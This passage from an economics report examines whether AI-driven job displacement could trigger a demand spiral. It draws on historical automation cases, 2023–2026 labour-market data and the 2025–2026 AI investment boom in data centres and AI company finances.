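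These figures don't fully explain why employment stayed stable. With 35% fewer tellers per branch and 43% more urban branches, the total number of tellers falls by about 7%. To keep it level, banks would have needed 54% more urban branches, so growth elsewhere or in other years must have made up the difference. Bank deregulation, as well as cash machines, encouraged the new branches, according to an article quoted on the forum Hacker News, which is a weak source. Without deregulation, many tellers might have lost their jobs to the machines.

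The growth ended around 2010. The number of branches peaked at over 90,000 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000, according to the Richmond Fed. Teller employment has dropped nearly 30%, to just over 340,000, and job advertisements almost two-thirds, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. The University of Michigan's Ford School reports a 15% fall between 2022 and 2023, and attributes the branch closures largely to digital tools such as mobile cheque deposit.

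Cash machines did part of a teller's work and made branches cheaper to run, but banking apps made branches less necessary. The number of branches fell by about 22% and the number of tellers by nearly 30%, so closures account for most of the lost jobs. This differs from cotton, where demand for cloth levelled off. People still want to pay bills and move money, but they no longer need a branch to do it. Bessen's model excludes such cases because it assumes that no close substitute for the product becomes much cheaper.

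The delay mattered to workers. Someone who became a teller at 25 in 1980 was 55 when the decline began, and could have spent almost a whole career in the job. Someone hired in 2008 could not, because the decline began about two years later. Both faced automation, but the earlier worker was lucky that the technology of the time still required tellers.

### American farms and the Great Depression

Farm mechanization is the nearest precedent for the displacement loop, because the people who lost income were numerous enough for their reduced spending to affect others. In 1930 about a quarter of Americans lived on farms, and the number of tractors had more than tripled during the 1920s. Cotton weavers, operators and tellers were each a small share of their country's customers.

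Delli Gatti, Gallegati, Stiglitz and colleagues argue in *Mobility Constraints, Productivity Trends, and Extended Crises* that progress in farming helped cause the Depression. Demand for food is inelastic, meaning that people buy little more of it when it becomes cheaper. Suppose farms become more productive and grow 110 bushels instead of 100. If the price has to fall from $1 to 75 cents a bushel to sell the extra ten, farmers' income drops from $100 to $82.50.

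Normally, low incomes would push people into other work until farm prices recovered. But moving to a city and finding a factory job cost money, and many farmers had become too poor to afford it. They kept farming, which held wages down and added to the food surplus, so incomes fell further and kept them trapped on the land, much as with the handloom weavers. Farmers also bought fewer factory goods, which reduced factory workers' incomes and spread the slump. *Sectoral Imbalances and Long Run Crises* (Delli Gatti, Gallegati and colleagues, 2012) applies similar reasoning to the financial crisis of 2008, with manufacturing in the role of farming.

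Lower farm incomes from cheap food do not by themselves reduce total spending. In the example, farmers lost $17.50, but the people who bought their food paid $17.50 less and could spend it on other things. As with wages lost to AI, total spending falls only if the buyers spend less of that money than the farmers would have. Farm debt is the most likely reason for this difference, and it is the exception Krugman allowed in his criticism of the Citrini memo. When prices fell, a farmer who owed a fixed number of dollars on his land had to cut all his other spending, while a city family that saved a little on bread had no reason to spend more than usual.

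Many economists think monetary and banking failures, rather than farm productivity, were the main cause of the Great Depression. In their 1963 history of American money, Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the Federal Reserve for letting the money supply shrink by about a third between 1929 and 1933 as banks failed. Ben Bernanke later stressed that the failures also cut off credit to firms and farmers. The gold standard, which tied currencies to gold, stopped many governments from responding. Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs found that countries that abandoned it earlier recovered earlier, which is hard to explain by farm productivity.

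Timing also counts against farm technology as the main cause. Tractors spread steadily over two decades, but the prices farmers received fell by more than half in about three years, after the wider slump had begun. The Depression therefore caused much of the fall in farm income. The two accounts are still compatible. Thousands of American banks, mostly small and rural, had failed in the 1920s after lending to farmers who could not repay. Weak farm incomes could have made the banking system fragile before the monetary collapse turned a regional problem into a national one.

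Economists also disagree about what ended the Depression. Output grew quickly after 1933, when the United States let the dollar fall against gold and money began to flow in from abroad. Christina Romer credited this monetary expansion with nearly all of the recovery before 1942. Stiglitz has credited wartime government spending, which paid for a move from farms to factories that farmers could not afford themselves. Romer's account better explains the rise in output, which came before the mass move off the land, while Stiglitz's helps to explain why unemployment stayed high until the war. Both remedies were deliberate, so the Depression is a poor example of a downturn that stopped on its own.

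The farm population fell from about 30 million in 1940 to under 10 million in 1970, much faster than in the 1920s, but no depression followed. Factories and offices were hiring, so farm workers who left could find jobs. This weakens the idea that farm automation alone causes slumps. How much automation reduces total demand seems to depend heavily on whether the rest of the economy is growing.

The displacement loop was also missing a link, because poor sales did not make farmers mechanise faster. Tractor purchases collapsed in the early 1930s because farmers could not pay for them. Some economists think firms have automated more in the recessions since 1990, however. A tractor was a large purchase that a farmer could put off, whereas firms in the Citrini memo pay for AI out of the wages they save. A slump may therefore not protect office workers as it briefly protected farm hands.

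### The argument from history

Optimists about AI usually appeal to cases like these to argue that an economy can lose many tasks without a lasting fall in employment or in workers' total spending. They reason that automation makes a product cheaper, and people may buy so much more of it that the industry keeps its workers. If people don't buy enough, employers elsewhere develop new tasks that need workers. Both adjustments take time, but optimists argue that technology spreads slowly enough to allow them.

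Demand grew enough to make up for the labor that automation saved in American cotton mills and, with help from deregulation, in bank telling. It did not in farming, and eventually it stopped doing so in cotton. Whether it will with AI depends on the product. Few people would buy many more tax returns at half the price, but demand for software or medical advice could grow a great deal. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) expects both kinds of industry to exist at once, with painful moves for workers between them but perhaps no mass unemployment.

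The telephone study is the main evidence that new tasks replace automated ones, since cotton weavers waited decades for new tasks. It also shows that new tasks can arrive quickly without helping the people who lost the old ones much. A town's employment rate recovered because eighteen-year-olds became typists, while the former operators earned less or stopped working.

Slow diffusion protected some people much better than others. A technology that takes twenty years to spread across a country can still eliminate nearly all the operators' jobs in one town overnight. In 1820, most handloom weaving jobs remained, but the weavers had already lost over half their income. Speed matters most for total spending, because a slow spread gives other parts of the economy time to grow.

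Four cases are also a small sample, and three of them involved too few workers to test whether automation can cause a demand spiral. The only one that affected a large part of the population coincided with the worst slump in American history. Automation and the slump may have been only weakly linked, but optimists cannot count that case as a success.

### If AI also takes the new tasks

The main reply to the argument from history is that AI may learn the new tasks as well, a possibility that Korinek and Suh build into their model. A mechanical switch could connect calls but not type a letter, so the next group of young women could become typists. A single AI system can answer the telephone, write letters and keep accounts, and it may also be able to do whatever new work employers create.

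In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but he changed his mind within two years. He wrote in an 1821 letter that if machinery could do all the work that labour does, "there would be no demand for labor." Acemoglu and Johnson think that what he learned about the cotton workers' poverty probably influenced him.

Bessen accepts that demand for a product creates jobs only if people still make some of it, and he limits his argument to the ten or twenty years after 2018. He relies on the fact that machines have rarely taken over whole occupations. Of the 271 occupations in the US census of 1950, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. He also supported his forecast with the fact that AI in 2018 failed badly at many human tasks, but this evidence is now much more out of date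 than his census count.

Optimists answer that some necessary tasks will remain bottlenecks because they will be too hard or too expensive for AI. Flight, quoted by Lichtenberg, mentions physical work, personal relationships and supervision, and also legal liability, which often requires a person to take responsibility. Bank tellers are a real example, since advising customers became a larger part of their job once machines handled the cash.

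Whether a bottleneck protects jobs still depends on demand. Suppose a financial adviser spends 36 of her 40 hours a week on paperwork and four talking to clients. If AI does the paperwork almost for free, she can serve ten times as many clients, and the price of advice can fall by about 90%. If the price elasticity of demand is one, the number of clients also increases tenfold and every adviser keeps her job. If it is 0.5, the number of clients only roughly triples and about two-thirds of advisers lose their jobs, though those who stay might earn more.

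A bottleneck can also disappear when a new product makes the task unnecessary. Customers started banking on their phones, and the skills that had kept tellers employed for thirty years lost much of their value, even though no machine could match them. An AI system might likewise replace meetings with an adviser without being able to run one.

The other answer is that people will prefer a human for some work, as Korinek and Suh suggest for priests and judges. The historical evidence is mixed. Telephone callers learned to dial for themselves, passengers learned to press the lift button, and many bank customers stopped going to the counter when an app was quicker. They seem to have wanted the service more than the person. Small businesses kept relying on tellers because their needs varied and the machines could not meet them.

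Customers' preference for human workers may be stronger where the person is part of what they pay for, as with a therapist or a live musician. Such work could employ many more people if enough customers could afford it. It would also move some income from the owners of AI to workers, because owners who have all the goods they want could still pay for other people's time. How much of that time they would buy is unknown, because no earlier technology left people with only this kind of work to sell.

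## The displacement loop tested against data from 2023 to 2026

Economists can test the displacement loop link by link. For it to operate, AI must replace workers, those workers must spend less, firms that lose sales as a result must automate more, and the effect must be large enough to move a whole economy. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so economists now have four years of data, most of it American.

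### Does AI replace workers?

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose records include workers' ages, job titles and salaries. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses these records to track full-time workers at a fixed group of firms, between 3.5 and 5 million people each month, up to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, using ratings that GPT-4 helped produce.

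Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the group of jobs most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two exposed groups is now 19% below what it would be if it had kept pace with the other three, compared with 15% below a year earlier. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) summarizes the update.

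The firms shrank these jobs by hiring fewer beginners. Dismissals and departures fell among young workers, at least as much in the exposed occupations as in the others. Employment grew about 10% among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups, the nearest match to the product manager in the Citrini memo. Closing the gap for young workers would have raised total employment at these firms by at most 1.2%, because young people made up less than a tenth of the sample and 57% of them worked in the exposed groups.

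Two other changes could have hurt young office workers even without AI. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and remote work may have made firms less willing to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the gap in employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, with and without controls for each of these explanations.

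| What the estimate allows for | Gap for ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three together | 8 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap here, although the measure of sensitivity to them uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. Remote work explains a little of the gap, but Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that it explained much more. Controlling for education halves the gap, and with all three controls the estimate is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

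It is hard to say whether the education result counts against AI as the cause. Language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so allowing for degrees may remove part of AI's effect. But something else may have affected graduates, such as poor teaching during the pandemic. Data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude give some support to AI as the cause. Young people lost ground in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but there was no similar pattern in occupations where users mostly work alongside it.

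The exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was due anyway. They have fallen by about 30 points relative to the least exposed occupations since mid-2020. The first 13 points reversed the boom, and the other 17 took them below their pre-pandemic level, which a simple return to normal would not have done.

The size of the effect is much less certain outside ADP's client firms, which are larger than average. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 2 points, which could be chance, in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey and 13 points in the ADP data. Changes in how the bureau weights its survey account for some of the difference. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. The decline therefore looks real in these industries, but the national figure could be far smaller than 19%.

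Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms use AI, the executives themselves use it for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expect AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. According to the Polish technology site Spider's Web, that would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries, and about two-thirds of the expected fall in Britain would come from hiring less (*Szefowie przyznają, że AI nie zwiększa produktywności. I dalej tną etaty*, 2026).

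Those plans fit the payroll data but not a demand spiral, or at least not well, because the same executives expect AI to raise their output by 0.8%. Executives may be poor judges, since they answer for their own firms, and a company that loses customers to a rival with better AI might not recognise AI as the cause. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and also found small expected job losses. Large companies planned to cut clerical posts, while small ones planned to add technical staff.

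Slower hiring of beginners in office jobs exposed to AI is therefore well established. AI is a likely but unproven cause, and the evidence for general displacement is weak. A rise in dismissals among experienced workers in exposed jobs would do most to change that judgement, because they have large salaries to lose and mortgages to pay.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Company announcements suggest that such dismissals have already begun. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers cited AI for 112,713 cuts in the first seven months of 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). That was about 24% of all announced cuts, and more than twice the number attributed to AI in all of 2025. But American employers lay off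 or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, so the cuts attributed to AI were at most about 1% of all layoffs and dismissals over those seven months.

The share of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies too erratically to measure how well AI can replace people. Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts As Layoffs Surge* (2026) reports that this share rose from 7% in January to nearly 40% in May. Employers then hardly mentioned AI for three months before citing it for 28% of cuts in November, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71%*. A few large companies can swing a monthly total, but AI's ability to replace people did not rise and fall that sharply within months.

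Total layoffs fell even as companies blamed more of them on AI. Employers announced 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier, according to the Russian news agency Interfax in *Число увольнений в компаниях США в январе-ноябре упало до минимума* (2026). The 2025 figure included about 315,000 cuts that employers linked to the federal government's efficiency drive, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Here's why it's so hard to find a job* (2025). The 2026 total is still about a fifth lower if those cuts are excluded. Some of the layoffs that companies now blame on AI would probably have happened anyway, and companies would have given another reason for them.

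Companies have a reason to attribute job cuts to AI, since this presents the cuts as progress rather than as the result of weak sales. The economist Carl-Benedikt Frey told The Irish Times, in *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026), that he had seen no compelling evidence that these firms were automating much work, and that many wanted to impress investors. But an analysis in the same article found that fewer than half of the announcements raised the share price the next day, and that companies citing AI trailed the Nasdaq by almost 10% over the following 30 trading days.

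Since March 2025, New York has asked firms that file notice of a mass layoff whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. More than 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, filed notices in the first year, and none said that it had, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York's Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026). Layoff announcements that blame AI multiplied only near the end of that first year, but employers nationwide had already cited it for almost 55,000 job cuts in 2025. Companies gain nothing by reporting automation on a state form, so the lack of such reports is weak evidence that AI isn't causing layoffs. Companies' claims to shareholders are also weak evidence that it is.

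Companies sometimes cut jobs to fund AI spending, even when AI doesn't take over the work. The software company Atlassian cut 1,600 jobs in March 2026 to "self-fund further investment in AI". Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoffs, told CBS News in *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) that companies are spending the money for such roles on AI, whether or not AI is replacing the jobs. Workers lose their pay either way, so these cuts could also feed the displacement loop. But a company can dismiss only so many people whose work still needs doing.

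The count can also be too low because it leaves out jobs that firms never filled, and the payroll data suggest that AI has affected employment mostly in this way.

### Do displaced workers spend less?

Economists know a lot about this link from layoffs unrelated to AI. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter used Social Security records to follow American men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs from 1980 onwards. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6% went on to lose earnings worth 1.4 years of their old pay, compared with 2.8 years for those laid off when it was above 8%. A laid-off worker therefore loses about twice as much income in a deep slump, so the displacement loop would grow stronger as it raised unemployment.

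Spending falls by less than income, at least at first. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel studied the bank accounts of Americans who received unemployment benefit. Their spending on everyday goods and services dropped by about 6% when they lost their jobs, and by about another 12% when the benefit ran out. The benefit would protect a well-paid worker much less. California caps it at $450 a week, which would replace about 13% of a $180,000 salary. Savings could delay the fall in her spending, as in the Citrini memo.

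New graduates who can't find work never had a salary to lose, so no household's spending visibly falls as it would after a layoff. Total spending is still lower than it would have been if they had been hired. Some of them take other jobs, and employment of young people in occupations less exposed to AI has grown.

The Citrini memo makes this link look strong by assuming that the top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending. Moody's Analytics has published estimates close to half. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of household spending, the top *fifth* of households by income accounted for only about 39% in 2023, so the top tenth must have accounted for less than that. Rich households are hard to survey and probably under-report their spending, so the true share may lie between the two estimates. If it is 30%, a given percentage cut in high earners' spending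 reduces total spending by two-fifths less than the memo's figure implies.

So far the direct effect on consumer spending must be tiny. If each of the 112,713 people in the Challenger count had cut their spending by $100,000 a year, which is surely too much, the total would be about $11 billion, or roughly 0.05% of what American consumers spend. A December 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*, described consumer spending as robust and credited it with limiting job cuts.

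This link is well established for people who lose their jobs in general, but nobody has measured it for people who lose them to AI. The most informative new evidence would come from people who are still employed. If bank data showed employees in exposed occupations saving more of an unchanged salary, as the frightened professionals in the memo do, the loop could be many times stronger than we would estimate from layoffs alone.

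### Do squeezed firms automate more?

Economists have studied the third link mainly through routine jobs, such as assembly work and bookkeeping, which follow set procedures. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that 88% of the fall in the share of Americans in such jobs between 1990 and 2017 happened in or right around recessions, according to NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026). The three recessions in that period lasted less than three years in total.

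The timing alone doesn't show that falling sales made firms automate. Factories cut staff in any recession, and foreign competition could be part of the reason the jobs did not come back. Recessions might also only bring automation forward. A firm that would have replaced its bookkeepers over five years may do it in one, while business is slow and a reorganisation disrupts less. In that case the loop would be stronger during the slump and weaker after it, because less work would remain to automate.

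Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn came closer to a test by comparing millions of job advertisements across American cities before and after the 2008 crisis. Employers in the worst-hit cities raised their requirements for education, experience and computer skills more than employers elsewhere did, and most of all for routine office jobs. The higher requirements lasted until at least the end of 2015. Cities and firms that raised requirements more also tended to invest more in equipment, so Hershbein and Kahn concluded that the recession had sped up the move to new technology.

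Employers can also raise job requirements simply because they have many applicants. Alicia Sasser Modestino, Daniel Shoag and Joshua Ballance found that requirements eased as the job market improved between 2010 and 2014. The surplus of applicants explains some of the rise in requirements after 2008, but not the part that lasted or the investment that came with it.

Evidence from other countries is less favourable. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. Output recovered more slowly after the recent ones, but employment did not. Industries with many routine tasks, or with more exposure to robots, did not regain jobs more slowly than others. American employers can dismiss people more easily than most European ones, which might be why the pattern shows up mainly in the United States. The two sets of findings also concern different outcomes,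 and total employment in an industry can recover while its routine jobs disappear.

Nobody has been able to test this link for AI, because the United States has had no recession since capable language models appeared. Firms can start using AI without the large purchase that held farmers back in the 1930s, which suggests a stronger link, but NPR notes that a downturn could leave businesses with less money to invest in AI. A possible early sign came in November 2026, when makers of consumer products announced 16,807 job cuts, the most in any month since at least 2012. Andy Challenger said that such companies were now linking AI to their long-term plans, and that firms were still adjusting to higher costs. The monthly totals do not show whether the companies that cite AI are the ones under the most pressure.

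For past technology, the link has moderate support in American data and little elsewhere, but no one has measured it for AI. Researchers could test it in the next downturn by comparing firms in the same industry. The link holds if the firms whose sales fall furthest also spend more on AI and cut the jobs most exposed to it, and probably doesn't if they cancel their AI subscriptions along with other spending.

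### Is there an effect on the whole economy?

Employment statistics show no spiral. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and claims for unemployment benefits had just reached their lowest level in 57½ years. Job openings rose to 7.74 million in October 2026, the highest in almost two and a half years, whereas the Citrini scenario has them starting to drop that month.

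Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. But retirements and tighter immigration have slowed workforce growth so much that the economy may need no more than 40,000 new jobs a month, and perhaps none, to keep unemployment steady. It added an average of 70,000 a month in 2026, compared with 9,700 in 2025, according to *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). AI investment created some of the new jobs. Construction firms, which had shed 4,000 workers in 2025, added 95,000 in the first ten months of 2026, partly to build data centres, according to *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

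Unemployment would also fall if people gave up looking for work, because they would no longer count as unemployed. The labour force shrank by about 1.04 million in the year to November, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*. If they had all stayed in it without finding jobs, the rate would have been about 4.6%, almost the same as a year before. The number of people outside the labour force who say they want a job also fell in November, to 5.5 million.

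Two figures are less reassuring. Hourly pay rose by only 3% over the year, the smallest gain in almost six years, even though low unemployment usually pushes wages up. Weak hiring may have left workers with less power to bargain for raises, and the Reuters report lists uncertainty about AI among several reasons firms are leaving jobs unfilled. Finance, which has many office jobs exposed to AI, has lost 129,000 jobs since May 2025, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*.

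The labour share has also been falling. In the third quarter of 2025 it was 53.8% of output in American non-farm businesses, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. But it had fallen by about ten points since 2000, mostly before ChatGPT existed. In the Citrini memo's scenario, it loses ten points in four years. A fall of two or more points in a single year, outside the usual swings after a recession, would be a sign that AI had sped up the decline.

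Productivity, meaning output per hour of work, should rise if AI is doing people's jobs. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey estimated that AI had raised sales per employee by 0.29% over three years, according to Spider's Web. That is about 0.1% a year, far too little to detect in national statistics, where productivity growth can change by several percentage points between quarters. Baslandze and colleagues found smaller gains in revenue than executives believed AI had produced, and think the revenue may take time to arrive.

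An article in Fortune compares this with the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s. It may not do so again, but the precedent is a good reason not to assume that flat results in the first few years will last.

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely between surveys. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey found that 5.4% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in February 2024. The figure was about 18% by the end of 2025, but part of the rise came from the bureau widening the question to cover any part of the business. Most American firms are very small, which probably explains why the share is so far below the 69% that Yotzov and colleagues found. Baslandze and colleagues describe most adoption as shallow and based mainly on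 subscriptions.

Four years without an aggregate effect are weak evidence of what AI could do if most firms used it heavily. The statistics also can't detect a small effect. In November, employers blamed AI for 20,992 job cuts, while the government revised its job figures for the two previous months down by 78,000. If AI removed 20,000 jobs every month, the loss would be 240,000 a year, or about 0.15% of American employment, and ordinary revisions could hide it for a long time.

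The data do rule out a spiral that is already under way. To reach the memo's 10.2% by June 2028, unemployment would have to rise by 6.2 points in 19 months. During the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, it took 22 months from December 2007 to rise by five points. A rise as fast as the memo's would show up within a few months, however noisy each report was.

The Federal Reserve also has room to respond. In early December 2026 investors expected it to raise its main interest rate to about 4.1%, because inflation was above its 2% target and rising. It could cut rates if spending began to collapse, though that would be harder if prices were still rising quickly.

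An ordinary recession could easily come before an AI spiral, and some people would blame AI for it. The two should look different in the data. In most recessions, firms cut their purchases of new technology along with their staff. In an AI spiral, unemployment would rise and consumer spending would weaken, but output per hour would grow faster and firms with falling sales would keep buying more AI.

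## The AI investment boom of 2025 and 2026

AI has had little visible effect on total employment so far, but spending on chips and data centres has already moved stock markets and left some of the world's most profitable companies short of cash. This boom is a current example of the investment loop, in which AI companies use revenue and outside capital to buy compute and build better models.

### From revenue to data centres

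The first detailed figures for AI revenue came in October 2026, when Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from unnamed people who know what it told investors. Its third-quarter figures below are from *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026).

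| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17B | $10B |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6B | $10.9B |
| Basis | company disclosure | unnamed sources, unaudited |

The difference in revenue is partly due to accounting. Anthropic counts all sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to the Russian article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces. If the partners kept a hypothetical 20% of those sales, Anthropic's revenue would be about $15.3 billion if it counted only its own share.

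Companies and journalists often quote a run rate, which scales up recent sales to a full year. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $9 billion a year later and $47 billion by late May 2026, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. OpenAI's is harder to establish. In late September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) relied on unnamed sources for its figure, but OpenAI reportedly told investors that month that its run rate was about $50 billion. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and sales that quarter were running nearly 20% below the company's projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

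AI companies rent much of their compute from larger technology companies, which build the data centres. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to the Financial Times. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how their spending plans for 2026 grew during the year.

| Planned spending in 2026 | In January | In October |
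|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200B | $220B |
| Alphabet | $175–185B | $195–205B |
| Microsoft | over $140B (estimate) | $170B |
| Meta | $115–135B | $135–145B |
| Total | over $640B | $720–740B |

In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Alphabet expects to spend over $300 billion in 2027, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

The revenue that the extra compute brings in is hardest to measure. In the third quarter, cloud sales grew by 103% at Google, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 39% at Amazon, according to the German analysis *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). These figures are imperfect evidence because some of the largest cloud customers are AI companies spending their investors' money. If OpenAI raises $10 billion and rents chips with it, cloud revenue rises by $10 billion even if ChatGPT use doesn't grow.

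A rough calculation suggests that the boom doesn't yet pay for itself. If the $730 billion planned for 2026 buys things that last five years on average, they have to earn about $146 billion a year to recover their cost, before electricity, staff, interest and profit. In the third quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic together earned revenue at a rate of $108 billion a year, and OpenAI's costs were more than twice its revenue. This comparison leaves out the many other firms that rent cloud computing and the computing that Meta and Google use for advertising. It also leaves out the return needed on 2027 spending, which the companies plan to increase.

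### Outside capital and circular deals

Investors and lenders are covering the gap between what the largest technology companies spend and the cash they generate. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than the cash their operations generated, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft covered its spending from its own cash flow. The five companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Meta has also been seeking up to $95 billion from new shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

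Anthropic and OpenAI are in very different financial positions. Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, and its November share sale and accompanying private placement raised a record $107.3 billion. But it has also committed to about $900.9 billion of future purchases and leases, mostly for compute, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Only $70.7 billion is due within a year, so Anthropic has time to increase its revenue before it owes the rest. OpenAI is seeking at most $20 billion, which would cover less than two quarters of losses at the current rate.

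Outside capital makes the loop faster and less stable. A company that relies on investors to pay for chips may have to cut back as soon as they lower their expectations, even if its sales are still growing, while a company that pays for chips from its sales has to cut back only when sales disappoint.

Some of the outside capital comes from suppliers. In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker puts $10 billion into an AI company, which uses all of it to buy chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker gets its $10 billion back and reports $7 billion of profit on the sale. In effect, it has exchanged $3 billion of manufacturing for shares in the AI company. The shares could be a good investment, but the sale is not evidence that people want to pay for AI.

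Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC, Google and Microsoft bought the $26 billion of shares Anthropic sold in its private placement. InterCapital reports that Amazon, which rents computing power to Anthropic, committed another $25 billion to the company in April. But circular deals can't explain the whole boom, because about three-quarters of the money Anthropic raised in November came from the public offering.

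Guarantees may be riskier than investments. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases, nearly as much as its record quarterly revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026). The guarantee costs Nvidia little while OpenAI pays its rent, but if OpenAI stopped paying, Nvidia would owe the money just as demand for its chips was probably falling. In the telecom boom of the late 1990s, equipment makers lent money to young phone companies that bought their products, and lost both the loans and the customers when the boom ended.

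### What the boom takes from other uses

The boom's contribution to economic growth is easy to overstate. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software, about 4% of US GDP, accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. But GDP excludes imports, so a $10 billion data centre containing $6 billion of imported chips and servers adds $10 billion to investment but only $4 billion to GDP. Largely for this reason, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, put AI investment's contribution to US growth in 2025 at close to zero. Other estimates fall between these two, depending on which imports they count as AI equipment. Furman added that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, which would have helped other industries grow.

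When a company cuts staff to pay for AI, as Atlassian did, money moves directly from labour to capital. Data from Ramp, a business payments company, suggest that few firms spend enough on AI to need layoffs to fund it. *Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026) reports that since October 2023 monthly AI spending per employee has risen by $6,542 among the top 1% of firms and by $9.63 at the median firm. The first increase is about $78,500 a year, as much as many salaries, but the second is only $116. Many of the heaviest spenders may be AI start-ups that rent chips to build their own products.

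Data centres compete with other buyers for electricity and components. PJM, which runs the power grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, pays power stations to be available when demand is high. The price it pays rose from about $29 per megawatt a day for 2024–25 to $329 for 2026–27, and the grid's independent monitor blamed data centres for most of the initial jump. Memory is also scarce, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects higher memory and storage costs to add to the company's spending in the first half of 2027. Part of the growth in AI investment therefore pays for higher prices instead of more compute, which weakens the loop.

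### Brakes on construction

Late deliveries of rented data-centre capacity held Microsoft's third-quarter spending to $45.2 billion, below the planned $50 billion. Azure's sales still grew quickly, so weak demand was not the cause. Such shortages postpone purchases more than they cancel them.

Electricity is harder to buy quickly. United Daily News reports that Oracle plans to add seven gigawatts of data-centre capacity over the next few years. At about 750,000 American homes per gigawatt, that much power could supply more than five million homes. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and slower economic growth as possible limits on future compute.

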